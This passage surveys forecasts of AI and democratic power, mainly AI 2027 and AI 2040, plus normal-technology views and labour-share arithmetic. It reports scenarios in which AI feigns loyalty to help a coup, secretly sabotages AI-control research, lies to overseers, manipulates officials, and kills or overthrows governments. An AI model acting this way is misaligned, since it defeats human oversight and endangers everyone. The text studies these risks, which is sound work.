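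Forethought argues that a coup could go ahead even if nobody knows how to make AI reliably obedient, because AI that only pretended to be loyal might help someone seize power and take it for itself later. Citizens would lose their leverage when that person seized power. If the AI were obviously unreliable, a plotter would probably not risk a coup. Better methods for controlling AI would not remove the danger, since a president planning a coup could use them too.

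Kastner notes that AI loyal to a company's chief and AI that is merely using him would look the same from outside. That doubt might still deter some people. Filan argued that company chiefs already have comfortable lives, and that even a 5 percent chance of handing the world to a hostile AI should deter them. Davidson wasn't convinced, because a company already selling its AI everywhere would have accepted most of that risk, and making the AI loyal to its chief would not obviously add much. He conceded that a plotter would have to push his AI into the armed forces faster than his rivals pushed theirs, and that a chief who took the danger seriously would hesitate to do that.

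## AI 2027: what the public does while a few people control the AI

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a small committee gains control of the most powerful AI within a year, without any of its members staging a coup. The committee gains control through a government contract and an emergency law, while Americans continue to hold elections.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo forecast how AI would develop up to 2026, and OpenAI later hired him. He broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to continue the forecast, as his co-author Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and threw away several drafts. It first wrote the ending it found most plausible, in which the United States races ahead and AI systems take over. It then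 wrote a more hopeful one, in which the country slows down and people stay in control. The group recommends neither ending and is much less confident about events after 2026. It thinks the AI progress it describes in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

### From the first protest to the leak

In the story, a company called OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its own research. This leads to an intelligence explosion, very rapid progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI.

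In AI 2027, junior software engineers are struggling to find work by late 2026, while people who can manage teams of AI agents earn a great deal. The stock market has risen 30 percent in a year. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington, and nobody in power responds. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't mention the midterm elections that November, the obvious place for the protesters to turn next.

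In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release its new system, Agent-2, because it is dangerous, but keeps using it for research. About 200 researchers, 50 officials and the Chinese spies inside the company know what it can do, while most of Congress does not. In May the company sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will talk. Keeping the best models in-house also delays the job losses that would make people angry.

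OpenBrain releases a cheap version of its next system in July and announces that it has achieved AGI. Among Americans, 25 percent approve of the company and 60 percent disapprove. Many think AI is a plot by big technology companies to steal their jobs, but one American in ten now considers an AI "a close friend".

In August, the White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular but believes the country will lose catastrophically to China if it stops. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the stock market, and goes back to the arms race. Like the elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, it responds to public anger with money, but it gives the public no say over AI.

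Money may be enough at this stage because few people have been hurt so far. By October AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new ones, and unemployment has risen by only one percentage point over the past year.

### One vote, two endings

Researchers at OpenBrain find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is secretly sabotaging the work meant to keep AI under control. In October 2027 someone leaks their memo about it to the New York Times. Congress sends out subpoenas, and many legislators call stopping AI their top priority. European leaders demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem.

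The government responds by amending its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, where officials and company leaders manage the project together. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea when OpenBrain's employees protest. Their protest works, unlike the march by ten thousand people, even though most of the employees can no longer contribute anything useful to the research.

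The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending it votes 6–4 to continue, and humanity goes extinct. In the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humanity survives. The two votes differ by only two people changing sides. Kokotajlo and colleagues give two reasons for the slowdown vote: "immense public pressure" and the members' own fear of the AI. But the public is just as angry in the race ending, so its anger can at most tip a vote that is already close.

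### The race ending

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and carries on. In November China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, partly because his experts have made him afraid of AI that hides its goals. Most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the President shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

By then Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. Agent-5 becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials. The holiday season is happy, with rapid growth and less partisan politics, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. That is less than three months after the leak.

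In the race ending, Agent-5 is released to the public in 2028 and many people lose their jobs. Politicians who take its advice treat these workers so generously that they are happy to be replaced. People who had warned of disaster are mocked because none has come. The ending doesn't mention the US presidential election due that year, but the result would hardly matter, since the winner would presumably take Agent-5's advice too.

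By 2029 most people either pretend to do their jobs or live on a luxurious universal basic income. The American and Chinese AI systems agree on a joint successor, which the two governments believe will serve both countries. In 2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that none of this requires superhuman persuasion, and that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That much skill could plausibly sway a committee that already wants to trust its AI and beat China. It could less plausibly placate millions of people who have just lost their jobs, so the story relies heavily on the payments to keep them quiet.

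### The committee and the 2028 election

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the links that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. Outside experts catch Agent-4 lying, and the company shuts it down. OpenBrain then builds new systems that reason in English so that people can read their plans.

The public is still unhappy, but its demands conflict. Some people want to shut AI down, some want to race faster, some want the government to rescue them, and some blame the government for the whole problem. Congress approves a few payments for displaced workers, similar to those it made during the COVID pandemic.

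In November 2027, after the slowdown has narrowed OpenBrain's lead over China, the President uses the Defense Production Act to protect what remains of that lead. This 1950 law lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and has them sell it most of their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. He needs no new law to do this, and he persuades the companies' chief executives not to sue by giving them places in the merged project.

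The Oversight Committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Every member must approve changes to the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. The committee's orders override any single member's, and all members can read one another's conversations with the AI. These rules protect the members from one another. Some of them fantasise about taking over the world but fear that their allies or the AI would betray them, and a secret loyalty would be hard to hide in an AI whose reasoning people can read.

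By Super Tuesday in March 2028, voters care about AI more than any other issue, and mostly they want it to stop. No candidate offers that. They all promise to provide a safety net, to be tough on OpenBrain, and to combine beating China with staying safe in some way. By May both parties are promising a basic income for anyone who loses a job.

The committee also has to decide who may use its AI as a campaign adviser, a job it does better than any human strategist. Its members support different candidates, and they agree to give both major parties the same access. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this partly to idealism and partly to the threat that someone would tell the press. The members expect the courts, Congress and the public to react badly if the committee picks the next president. This is one of the few places in the story where fear of the public changes what the powerful do.

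The election isn't entirely fair, even though the candidates have equal access. In May OpenBrain gives the public a superhuman AI instructed to improve people's feelings about AI, and nobody tells them about the instructions. This presumably helps the party in office. In July the United States and China agree to replace their AI systems with a shared one that will enforce a peace treaty. The Vice President, who had been far behind, soon leads by five points.

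In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the Vice President runs for President in 2028. At town halls, people ask him who controls the AI, and he refers vaguely to a group of experts. His opponent wants Congress to take over, but he replies that Congress is too slow, and this mostly satisfies the public. He wins easily in November. By then the Oversight Committee, made up of government officials and tech executives, has controlled the leading AI for a year, and the country has begun to build a robot army that depends on it. The election decides who takes the President's seat on the committee, and presumably which other officials join him, but it gives voters no such influence over the executives.

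From 2029 everyone has enough to live on, through a basic income or makeshift government jobs, but wealth becomes far more unequal. Nearly all government revenue will soon come from AI companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to an impoverished country living on oil, citing Drago's work on the intelligence curse. The AI is skilled at public relations and quiets much of the dissent.

In this ending, protesters bring down China's government, but they succeed because whoever controls the AI wants them to. Around 2030, the Communist Party tries to suppress pro-democracy protests, and its own AI systems sabotage the effort. Those systems then help carry out a bloodless coup that the American and Chinese AI had planned for years.

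### Whether the committee gives up power

Kokotajlo and colleagues doubt that the committee could keep its power indefinitely without interfering in democratic politics. AI would be so cheap that people could use it to investigate who runs their country, and once they found out, they would demand that the committee hand its power to elected institutions. The committee could prevent this by giving the public only AI that hides the truth, but Kokotajlo and colleagues would count that as subverting democracy.

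The committee might lose its power if its members disagreed. If some plotted to end democracy, others could alert the press or Congress. Congress could do little if all the AI systems opposed it, but neither side of a divided committee could use them all for itself. Power might then spread to Congress, which is large enough to include more people who care about outsiders. Even if some legislators wanted to keep that power, others could delay them until voters decided at the next election.

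But some committee members may have no scruples about keeping power. Others may have broken the law on their way up and fear what AI investigators would find if they lost control. The AI could also show them how to keep power with very little risk by steering public opinion towards whatever the committee wanted, which might even look democratic.

Kokotajlo and colleagues find both outcomes plausible and give no odds. They think the struggle would most likely take place in 2028, and that by 2030 each of the ten to twenty people in charge would know whether he or she had a stable hold on power, even if outsiders did not. Lock-in could therefore happen during the election campaign without voters noticing. Even the good outcome depends on a quarrel among those in charge, because the public cannot make them give anything up on its own.

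### Where the public could have changed the outcome

The public misses several chances in the two endings. The changes suggested in the last column do not appear in the story.

| Moment | What stood in the way | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026: protest in Washington | People disagree about how much AI matters, and some are profiting from it | A party that campaigned on AI in the midterms |
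| January to September 2027: OpenBrain hides its best models | Secrecy | A law requiring companies to report what unreleased AI can do |
| October 2027: the leak | Speed, since the committee votes the same month | A rule, already in force, for halting AI that appears to deceive its makers |
| November 2027: China offers a treaty (race ending) | The President thinks he is winning | Inspection methods that both countries already trusted |
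| March 2028: the primaries (slowdown ending) | Every candidate promises to keep up with China | A treaty signed before the campaign |
| September 2028: voters ask who controls the AI (slowdown ending) | Secrecy about the committee, and a popular peace deal | Published names, rules and records of the committee |

Most of these remedies work only if someone adopts them before the crisis. Secrecy is probably the easiest problem to fix in advance, because a reporting law needs no agreement with China. Without such a law, the public depends on someone inside the company being willing to leak.

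AI 2027 describes Congress as too slow, divided and deferential to stop OpenBrain. Division, caused by rivalry with China, is a bigger obstacle than slowness, because Congress can act quickly when its members agree on what to do. In the scenario's slowdown ending, it passes payments for displaced workers soon after the leak. In March 2020, the real Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency.

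The story also leaves out an obvious source of leverage, since nobody strikes in either ending. During 2028 both countries rush to build robot factories and need large numbers of human workers, with AI telling each one which piece to install. If those workers walked out, the buildup would slow. Their inaction is understandable, because they are well paid, many have just lost other jobs, and most don't know where the project is heading. But the AI Futures Project tests a scenario by asking whether everyone has done what best serves their interests, and unions in particular might see the opportunity to strike.

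People outside the United States and China have even fewer chances to influence events, because they can't vote in American elections and few of them work in the new factories. In the comments on *Our first project*, the AI Futures Project post that launched the scenario, a software developer who said he was from a third-world country asked what he could do to help his family survive. In the slowdown ending, foreign aid and basic income eventually end poverty in countries like his, but nobody there has any say in it.

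### How the forecast has fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the story's first year with what happened. They estimated that measurable progress, such as test scores and company revenue, moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a higher average, 75 percent, but nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. They judged that most of the story's descriptions of AI agents and their uses were on schedule.

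At 65 percent of the pace in AI 2027, progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have since moved earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder", AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the summer of 2026, the project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, and its members' dates had moved slightly earlier. At Kokotajlo's figure of 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

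The group's favourite method relies on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and would put the automated coder in spring 2028. But a METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thinks this is too low. Starting from 1.2, reaching 20 times normal speed at the same growth rate would take about 33 months, until spring 2029.

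In the original story, superintelligence arrives before the November 2028 presidential election. If automated coding arrived in spring 2028 and superintelligence a year or two later, Americans would choose a president in the middle of the intelligence explosion. If automated coding arrived in spring 2029, the election would come first. Either timeline would give voters a better chance than they have in the story, provided the companies had told them what was happening.

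The dates also leave out any slowdown that governments impose, because the AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but they can't show whether public pressure would work. Brendan Halstead, a member of the group, is unsure even about the technical side. He gives the automated coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035.

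AI 2027 predicted that China would start to merge its AI companies into one national project in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project says this does not seem to have happened, though Chinese models are about seven months behind the American ones, close to the six months predicted. In the story, the main reason the President gives for ignoring the public is rivalry with China. That reason would be weaker if the Chinese government were less committed to the race, although American politicians could still use it.

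The leading American companies are also much closer together than in the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that they were zero to two months apart, while OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead in the story. A reader of the launch post had objected that many competing AI systems were more likely than one or two. With no clear leader, a president would find it harder to choose which company should absorb the others, and rivals would have more reason to release their best models instead of hiding them.

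### Public opinion and protest in 2026

The AI Futures Project calls AI 2027's forecast of public concern about AI "our biggest predictive error" so far, because the survey it uses to track that concern has shown no increase. The group suspects that it chose a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent to it than a year earlier. That may be right, but the measure is close to the one that matters politically, because people can dislike AI and still vote on the cost of living. In the story, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain, but even after the leak only 20 percent call AI the country's most important problem.

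If the public keeps paying less attention to AI than Kokotajlo and colleagues expected, while the technology keeps advancing at three-quarters of the pace they predicted, a leak like the one in the scenario would cause less outrage, and the slowdown vote would be less likely. AI 2027 dates its 10,000-person protest to late 2026, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

The backlash that has reached politics is mostly opposition to data centres. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, found that this opposition had become a campaign issue in the United States. It gave its prediction only partial credit because it had also predicted an effect on the 2026 election results, and Americans don't vote until November.

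Residents who fight a data centre are often worried about electricity bills, water or noise, and may have no view on superintelligence. But they have leverage that the marchers in AI 2027 lack, because a company needs land, power and usually a local permit before it can build. A town council that refuses can delay a project for months, whatever its reasons. In the story, the American and Chinese governments remove this obstacle in 2028 by creating special economic zones for AI and robot factories, where the usual rules don't apply.

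## AI 2040: a plan in which most people stop working and democracy survives

The AI Futures Project had earlier forecast a race that ends in extinction or in rule by a committee. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A", is another year-by-year story, but it describes what the forecasters would like governments to do instead. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded that month, Kokotajlo says he and his co-authors put the chance of governments doing something like this plan at between 5 and 20 percent.

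In AI 2040, the United States and China agree to limit AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Nearly all Americans lose their jobs before then, but they become very rich and still elect their government. Kokotajlo explained why this looks unstable when he told 80,000 Hours that governments will have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

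### The agreement with China

AI is the main issue in the story's 2028 election. The new president could let the companies race, slow them by a few months, sabotage Chinese AI, or try to shut down AI development. He offers China a deal instead, and it takes effect in 2029.

Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the deal could work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors from both countries can follow each new chip to its buyer. The group estimates that inspectors would find 98.5 percent of existing chips by using sales records and looking for large data centres. The chips then go to approved data centres, which the other country's inspectors can enter.

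Companies can keep improving their AI, but only up to a ceiling that the United States and China raise together. In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts, and put huge numbers of these AI systems to work on making more advanced AI safe. Companies also have to publish how they train their models, which lets others catch up. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the chips that the other has added since the deal began. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that neither would have to bomb the other's homeland to do this.

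In AI 2027, the president ignores public anger because he fears losing to China. The deal in Plan A helps ordinary people by taking away that excuse, but its ceiling on AI capability does nothing for their jobs. Kokotajlo wants to pause at a level where AI is weak enough to control and strong enough to double the economy every year, and at that level employers no longer need most people. A lower ceiling would have preserved workers' leverage, but growth would have been slower and there would have been fewer AI researchers to work on safety.

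### From the 2028 election to the last jobs

Until 2028 the scenario looks much like the present. Software engineers manage AI agents instead of writing code, and many of them earn a lot. By 2033, companies are running 60 million AI agents around the clock at 20 times human speed, according to Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. A week has 168 hours and a working week 40, so these agents put in as many hours of thinking as about five billion full-time office workers, while the world has fewer than four billion workers today.

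At this point the economy is growing by about 85 percent a year. Governments worry that such growth is destabilising, so they hold it to roughly one doubling a year by limiting how many chips and robots companies can add. Companies have to buy permits at auction, and the American government uses the proceeds to pay every citizen a dividend.

Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Paying $25,000 to 340 million Americans would cost $8.5 trillion, more than the federal budget in 2025. But $25,000 is less than half of what a typical full-time worker earns now, so people who lost their jobs that year might well be angry, even with prices falling.

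The second figure is 64 times the first. An economy that doubles each year only quadruples in two years, so most of the increase must come from elsewhere. Alexander adjusts his figures for a steep fall in prices, and the government links the dividend to computing power, which grows faster than almost everything else. Webull reports $1 million for 2035. Either sum would make an ordinary family richer than nearly anyone is today, so the exact amount matters little.

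In AI 2040, only 8 percent of Americans, including children and pensioners, have paid work by 2036 or 2037, compared with nearly half now. Robots have built new homes for anyone who wants one. Kokotajlo expects people to enjoy the wealth and to find the other changes "very bewildering and scary". Political parties break up and re-form around issues that nobody argues about today.

People in other countries get a smaller dividend. A commenter on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI* points out that the group's only stated reason is that equal payments would be less plausible. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections, so the group seems to assume that payments depend on voters rather than generosity.

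### Why a government would keep paying

The agreement with China does little to protect the dividend. Kokotajlo says the limit on growth, which funds the dividend, is not one of Plan A's core principles. Chinese inspectors would check American data centres but would have no reason to check whether Americans had received their money. The payments depend on American law, and a government funded by permit sales would have only a weak financial motive to look after its people, as Drago and Laine describe.

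Linking the dividend to computing power helps somewhat, because the payment rises without a new vote each year, but a legislature could still change the formula. Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth every year since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to pay the full amount, but the legislature has usually approved less than the old formula would give. Voters have kept the dividend for four decades, but they have not been able to protect its size.

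In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau argues that governments would pay out of self-interest, because the agreement would lose political support if the public bore the disruption while a few firms took the gains. This is probably right for the early 2030s, when most people still have jobs and any party could campaign against the deal, but later it is right only if elections still determine what governments do.

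Kokotajlo's best argument is that the dividend gives people power. Someone who receives $1.6 million a year can save most of it, buy shares, hire lawyers and pay for a political campaign. If the government stopped the payments after five years, it would face a population of millionaires, who would be harder to ignore than destitute people, provided the courts still protected their property.

### Better advice for voters

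Kokotajlo and his co-authors also hope that voters will become much better informed. In their story, the public, politicians and journalists all consult the same AI forecasters, which are demonstrably good at predicting the effects of policies. Alexander calls this the group's "excuse" for why a rigid political system suddenly does sensible things. Because companies publish their training methods, outside experts can check whether an AI adviser secretly favours its maker's candidate. Governments also agree to limit extremely persuasive AI.

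In AI 2040, working lie detectors arrive in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to take the test on what they have done and what they plan to do. Kokotajlo says powerful people could instead use lie detectors to find potential whistleblowers. He would still allow them, because under a ban a secret military project might have the only ones. Which use prevails depends mostly on who can demand a test from whom. Voters can demand one from a candidate because the candidate needs their votes, so a president who no longer needs votes can refuse.

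In AI 2027, most of the public doesn't understand what is happening to them. Good advice could help them a great deal by showing them early that they were losing influence, while they could still strike. In AI 2040, few people have jobs by 2037, so most can't strike, and an honest adviser could only tell them what to vote for.

### Many AI companies, and a way back

Spreading AI among many companies and countries depends much less on anyone's goodwill. If dozens of firms have equally good systems, customers can leave one that cheats them, and no chief executive controls enough AI systems to overpower all the others. However, citizens would not own this AI and could use it only as customers. Companies would publish their research but keep the finished models so that terrorists can't remove the safeguards.

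The power to destroy new chips depends on mutual suspicion, which is more reliable than trust, and it becomes a stronger deterrent every year because each country has more to lose. The two governments would decide whether to use it, but the people living on the dividend would lose the most, since the machines that produce nearly everything would be gone. Employers would need human workers again, so people would regain some leverage, but during an economic collapse and after years without practice.

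### Whether American leaders would choose it

Alexander acknowledges that the story makes America wise by "narrative fiat", while every other country acts in its own interests. This is a large concession, because the plan has to protect Americans from their own government. A commenter on the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that the document would persuade politicians, because they would find much of it too strange.

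A reader who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the group had left out the most tempting option. If voters hate AI companies and both candidates are looking for dramatic promises, one of them could offer to nationalise the companies. The Defense Production Act might supply the legal authority, and Prohibition shows that the country is capable of drastic measures. The reader also doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. Nationalisation is easier to explain to voters than a treaty about chips, but it would undo much of Plan A's protection for citizens by putting the best AI under the president.

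Kokotajlo replies to such doubts that politicians change their minds quickly when AI frightens them. The Trump administration opposed nearly all AI regulation, he says, and then ordered a stop to the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models. This example shows that governments can act fast, but not that they will choose well. He has also changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same. American voters could push for domestic regulation without waiting for China.

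### Why not slower, or not at all

Some critics want a much longer delay. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that controlling chips was not enough, because researchers who publish freely will probably find a way to build dangerous AI on modest hardware. He would make spreading such knowledge a crime. Others proposed much stricter limits on the supply of chips, which one of them thought could provide a delay of 15 to 30 years. The AI Futures Project answered that Plan A does slow the search for better methods, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

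The most cautious alternative in the scenario is "Plan S", a shutdown that keeps existing AI running but bans new systems. The group concedes that it might be better than Plan A. Its large advantage for workers is that many would keep their jobs and could still strike. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even today's AI would transform the economy over 20 years about as much as the internet did. People could still bargain over a change of that kind.

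Alexander prefers Plan A mainly because he expects any agreement to fail eventually. His examples are New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted about two years. If a shutdown collapsed after a decade, nobody would be any closer to making AI safe. Inspectors might also miss 1.5 percent of chips, and the group calculates that a secret project using them would need more than ten years to become dangerous.

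Yet the same doubt applies to Plan A, because an agreement that starts in 2029 has to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If each has a 20 percent chance of producing a president who abandons it, the agreement has a 64 percent chance of lasting until 2040. The AI Futures Project runs war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In roughly two that began with a version of Plan A, the players limited computing power without making research public, so they learned little about safety. A new administration then dropped the limits, and AI took over. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments follow the plan.

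The opposite worry is that AI will improve more slowly than the group expects. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that the plan would then delay useful inventions for nothing. Another answered that extreme concentration of power and gradual disempowerment would still be problems. Overestimating AI progress would be the least harmful mistake for citizens, because if AI stalled well below expert level, most of them would still have jobs.

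### Who restrains the state that enforces the rules

Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo in an interview whether the plan would help a president who wanted to be a dictator, since it lets governments decide which AI is safe and who may use how much computing power. He said it would not, because the plan prevents anyone from gaining a sudden, overwhelming lead, and because a president who trained AI to serve him secretly would have to publish the evidence. But he agreed that openness would not be enough to stop such a president.

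Publishing how AI is trained works well against the secret loyalties that Forethought worries about, but much less well against a president who openly orders the government's machines to obey him. In one of the war games, the players made AI safe, but the American president still became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Europe and many Americans tried to stop the president and failed.

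In a follow-up post that suggests further work on *Plan A*, the group says it is "especially uncertain" about American domestic governance and asks others to design a regulator that neither companies nor politicians can capture. Its main proposal for surveillance is an AI inspector that searches a person's data on that person's own devices, answers one permitted question, such as whether the person is a terrorist, and then deletes itself. This would be better than letting the government copy everything, as long as the government could not add its own questions.

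The last safeguard is added around 2040. Once researchers are confident that AI is safe, governments hand it what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes control of nuclear weapons. Elected leaders still make everyday policy. If one of them attempted a coup, the AI would refuse to take part, as soldiers can today, but more dependably.

How much this protects people depends on whose values the AI has. Alexander expects each country to choose its AI's values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. An AI that guarded the Chinese state might well treat a popular uprising as a coup. One of the scenario's authors wrote in a discussion of *AI 2040* that AI may not become wise enough for such decisions by default, and that he wished the group had thought about this more carefully.

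By the mid-2030s most Americans have stopped working, so the public can no longer protect itself by striking, and it has no incorruptible machines to protect it until the handover in 2040. For about five years it depends on elections, courts, its savings and the decency of whoever commands the armed forces. If AI is still not safe in 2040, the plan would extend the pause for as long as necessary. That is prudent, but it would also prolong the period in which the government could most easily stop paying people and listening to them.

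## Forecasts in which workers and voters keep their bargaining power

In AI 2040, nearly all Americans lose their jobs and have to rely on their votes for protection. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect most people to keep working for decades, so workers could still strike and governments would still need their taxes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They think it could change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, but slowly enough for companies, courts and governments to adapt.

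### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products from them, people learn to use the products, and organisations rebuild themselves around what the technology can do. The last stage takes longest. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one but kept the old belts and gears, which gained them little. It took about 40 years to work out that motors could go anywhere, so the whole factory could be arranged around the assembly line. Owners also had to change how they hired and trained workers.

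Narayanan told machine-learning researchers in July 2026, in a talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, that this last stage had not really started for AI, even in programming. One reason is that AI is unreliable. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes whether an AI agent gives the same result each time, copes with small changes and notices its own mistakes. An agent that always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks is useful, because a company can give it those tasks. An agent with a 30 percent chance of failing at any task will complete five in a row only about 17 percent of the time.

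In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, which gives people "many points of leverage". A hospital that wants AI to diagnose patients has to deal with doctors, regulators and malpractice law. They also think people confuse having access to AI with using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day.

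### Supervising AI as a job

As AI does more of the work, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time controlling it. Narayanan compares this to operating a crane, where the operator decides what the crane does but doesn't do the lifting. He estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's job, so if AI did that part instantly, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast. The rest of the job, such as finding out what customers want and taking responsibility for what the company releases, may grow.

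Narayanan also points out that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. His example of cash machines is less reassuring. They made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. But the number of American tellers has fallen a great deal since the late 2000s, as customers moved to banking by phone.

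People who supervise AI might bargain very well, just as a crane operator can stop a building site by staying at home. But one operator also does lifting that would otherwise take many labourers, who keep their leverage only if there is enough new work elsewhere. Supervisors could also lose their leverage if they stop understanding what they approve. Narayanan warns that using AI agents as black boxes would lead people to give up control gradually, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

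He thinks a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be terrible even if the AI meant well, and that preventing it will take hard political work. AI as Normal Technology describes its thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction. This makes the forecast weaker evidence that voters will keep their power, because it partly assumes they will use it.

### Obstacles that more intelligence does not remove

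Some people in the AI industry expect economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, compared with the 2 to 3 percent that counts as good today. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts this in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025). He argues that growth requires building real things, which takes materials and a lot of trial and error, and that a lack of intelligence isn't holding growth back.

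An engineer at a leading AI company suggested that AGI could bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, and that the obstacles are political. Residents don't want to pay more for one, unionised workers don't want machines to take their jobs, shop owners don't want the streets dug up, and the finance minister can't raise taxes. In some cities, armed gangs who resell water would fight to stop it. He thinks a superintelligent machine might understand all this but could not overcome it.

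Most of the people on Fukuyama's list are using leverage, because anyone who wants to build the system needs their money, work or consent. AI adoption is therefore slow partly because citizens have power. It would speed up if a government found a way round these people, as the American and Chinese governments do in *AI 2027* by creating special zones for robot factories. Although Fukuyama is sceptical about growth, he still worries about AI, and wrote in *We Need an AI Regulator* (2026) that the dangers were "here and now".

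### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on AI 2027. It discusses "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do it faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and people who lose one task to AI will probably be able to switch to another. They also agree that if strong AGI arrives within ten years, nothing about it will be normal, because it will be better than people at switching to new tasks.

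These forecasts disagree mainly about when workers will lose their bargaining power. In late 2025 the three AI 2027 forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do many jobs better than the best AI for at least the next 50 years. Someone who started work in 2025 might lose much of their bargaining power before turning 30 if Kokotajlo is right, but could retire before that happens if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

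The group also agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, government decisions or other critical systems, and that companies should accept independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It wants governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion like the one in AI 2027.

### How more AI can raise or lower labour's share

Whether workers gain from AI depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace human work. AI and human work are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, each needs the other, as a taxi needs a driver.

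Suppose an economy combines human work and AI with equal weights, and the amount of each is 1. Workers then get half of all income. Now let the amount of AI, A, rise to 10 while human work stays at 1. With σ for the elasticity, the labour share becomes

1 / (1 + A^((σ − 1)/σ))

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and labour's share rises to 1/1.1, or about 91 percent, because AI is plentiful and people are the bottleneck. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and labour's share falls to 1/(1 + √10), or about 24 percent.

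Wages rise in both cases. When σ is 0.5, output grows by about 80 percent and wages more than triple. When σ is 2, output more than quadruples and wages still double, but employers need workers less than before. At that value of σ, a general strike would cut output by 75 percent before the rise in AI and by only 42 percent after it. When σ is 0.5, a general strike stops all production at any level of AI.

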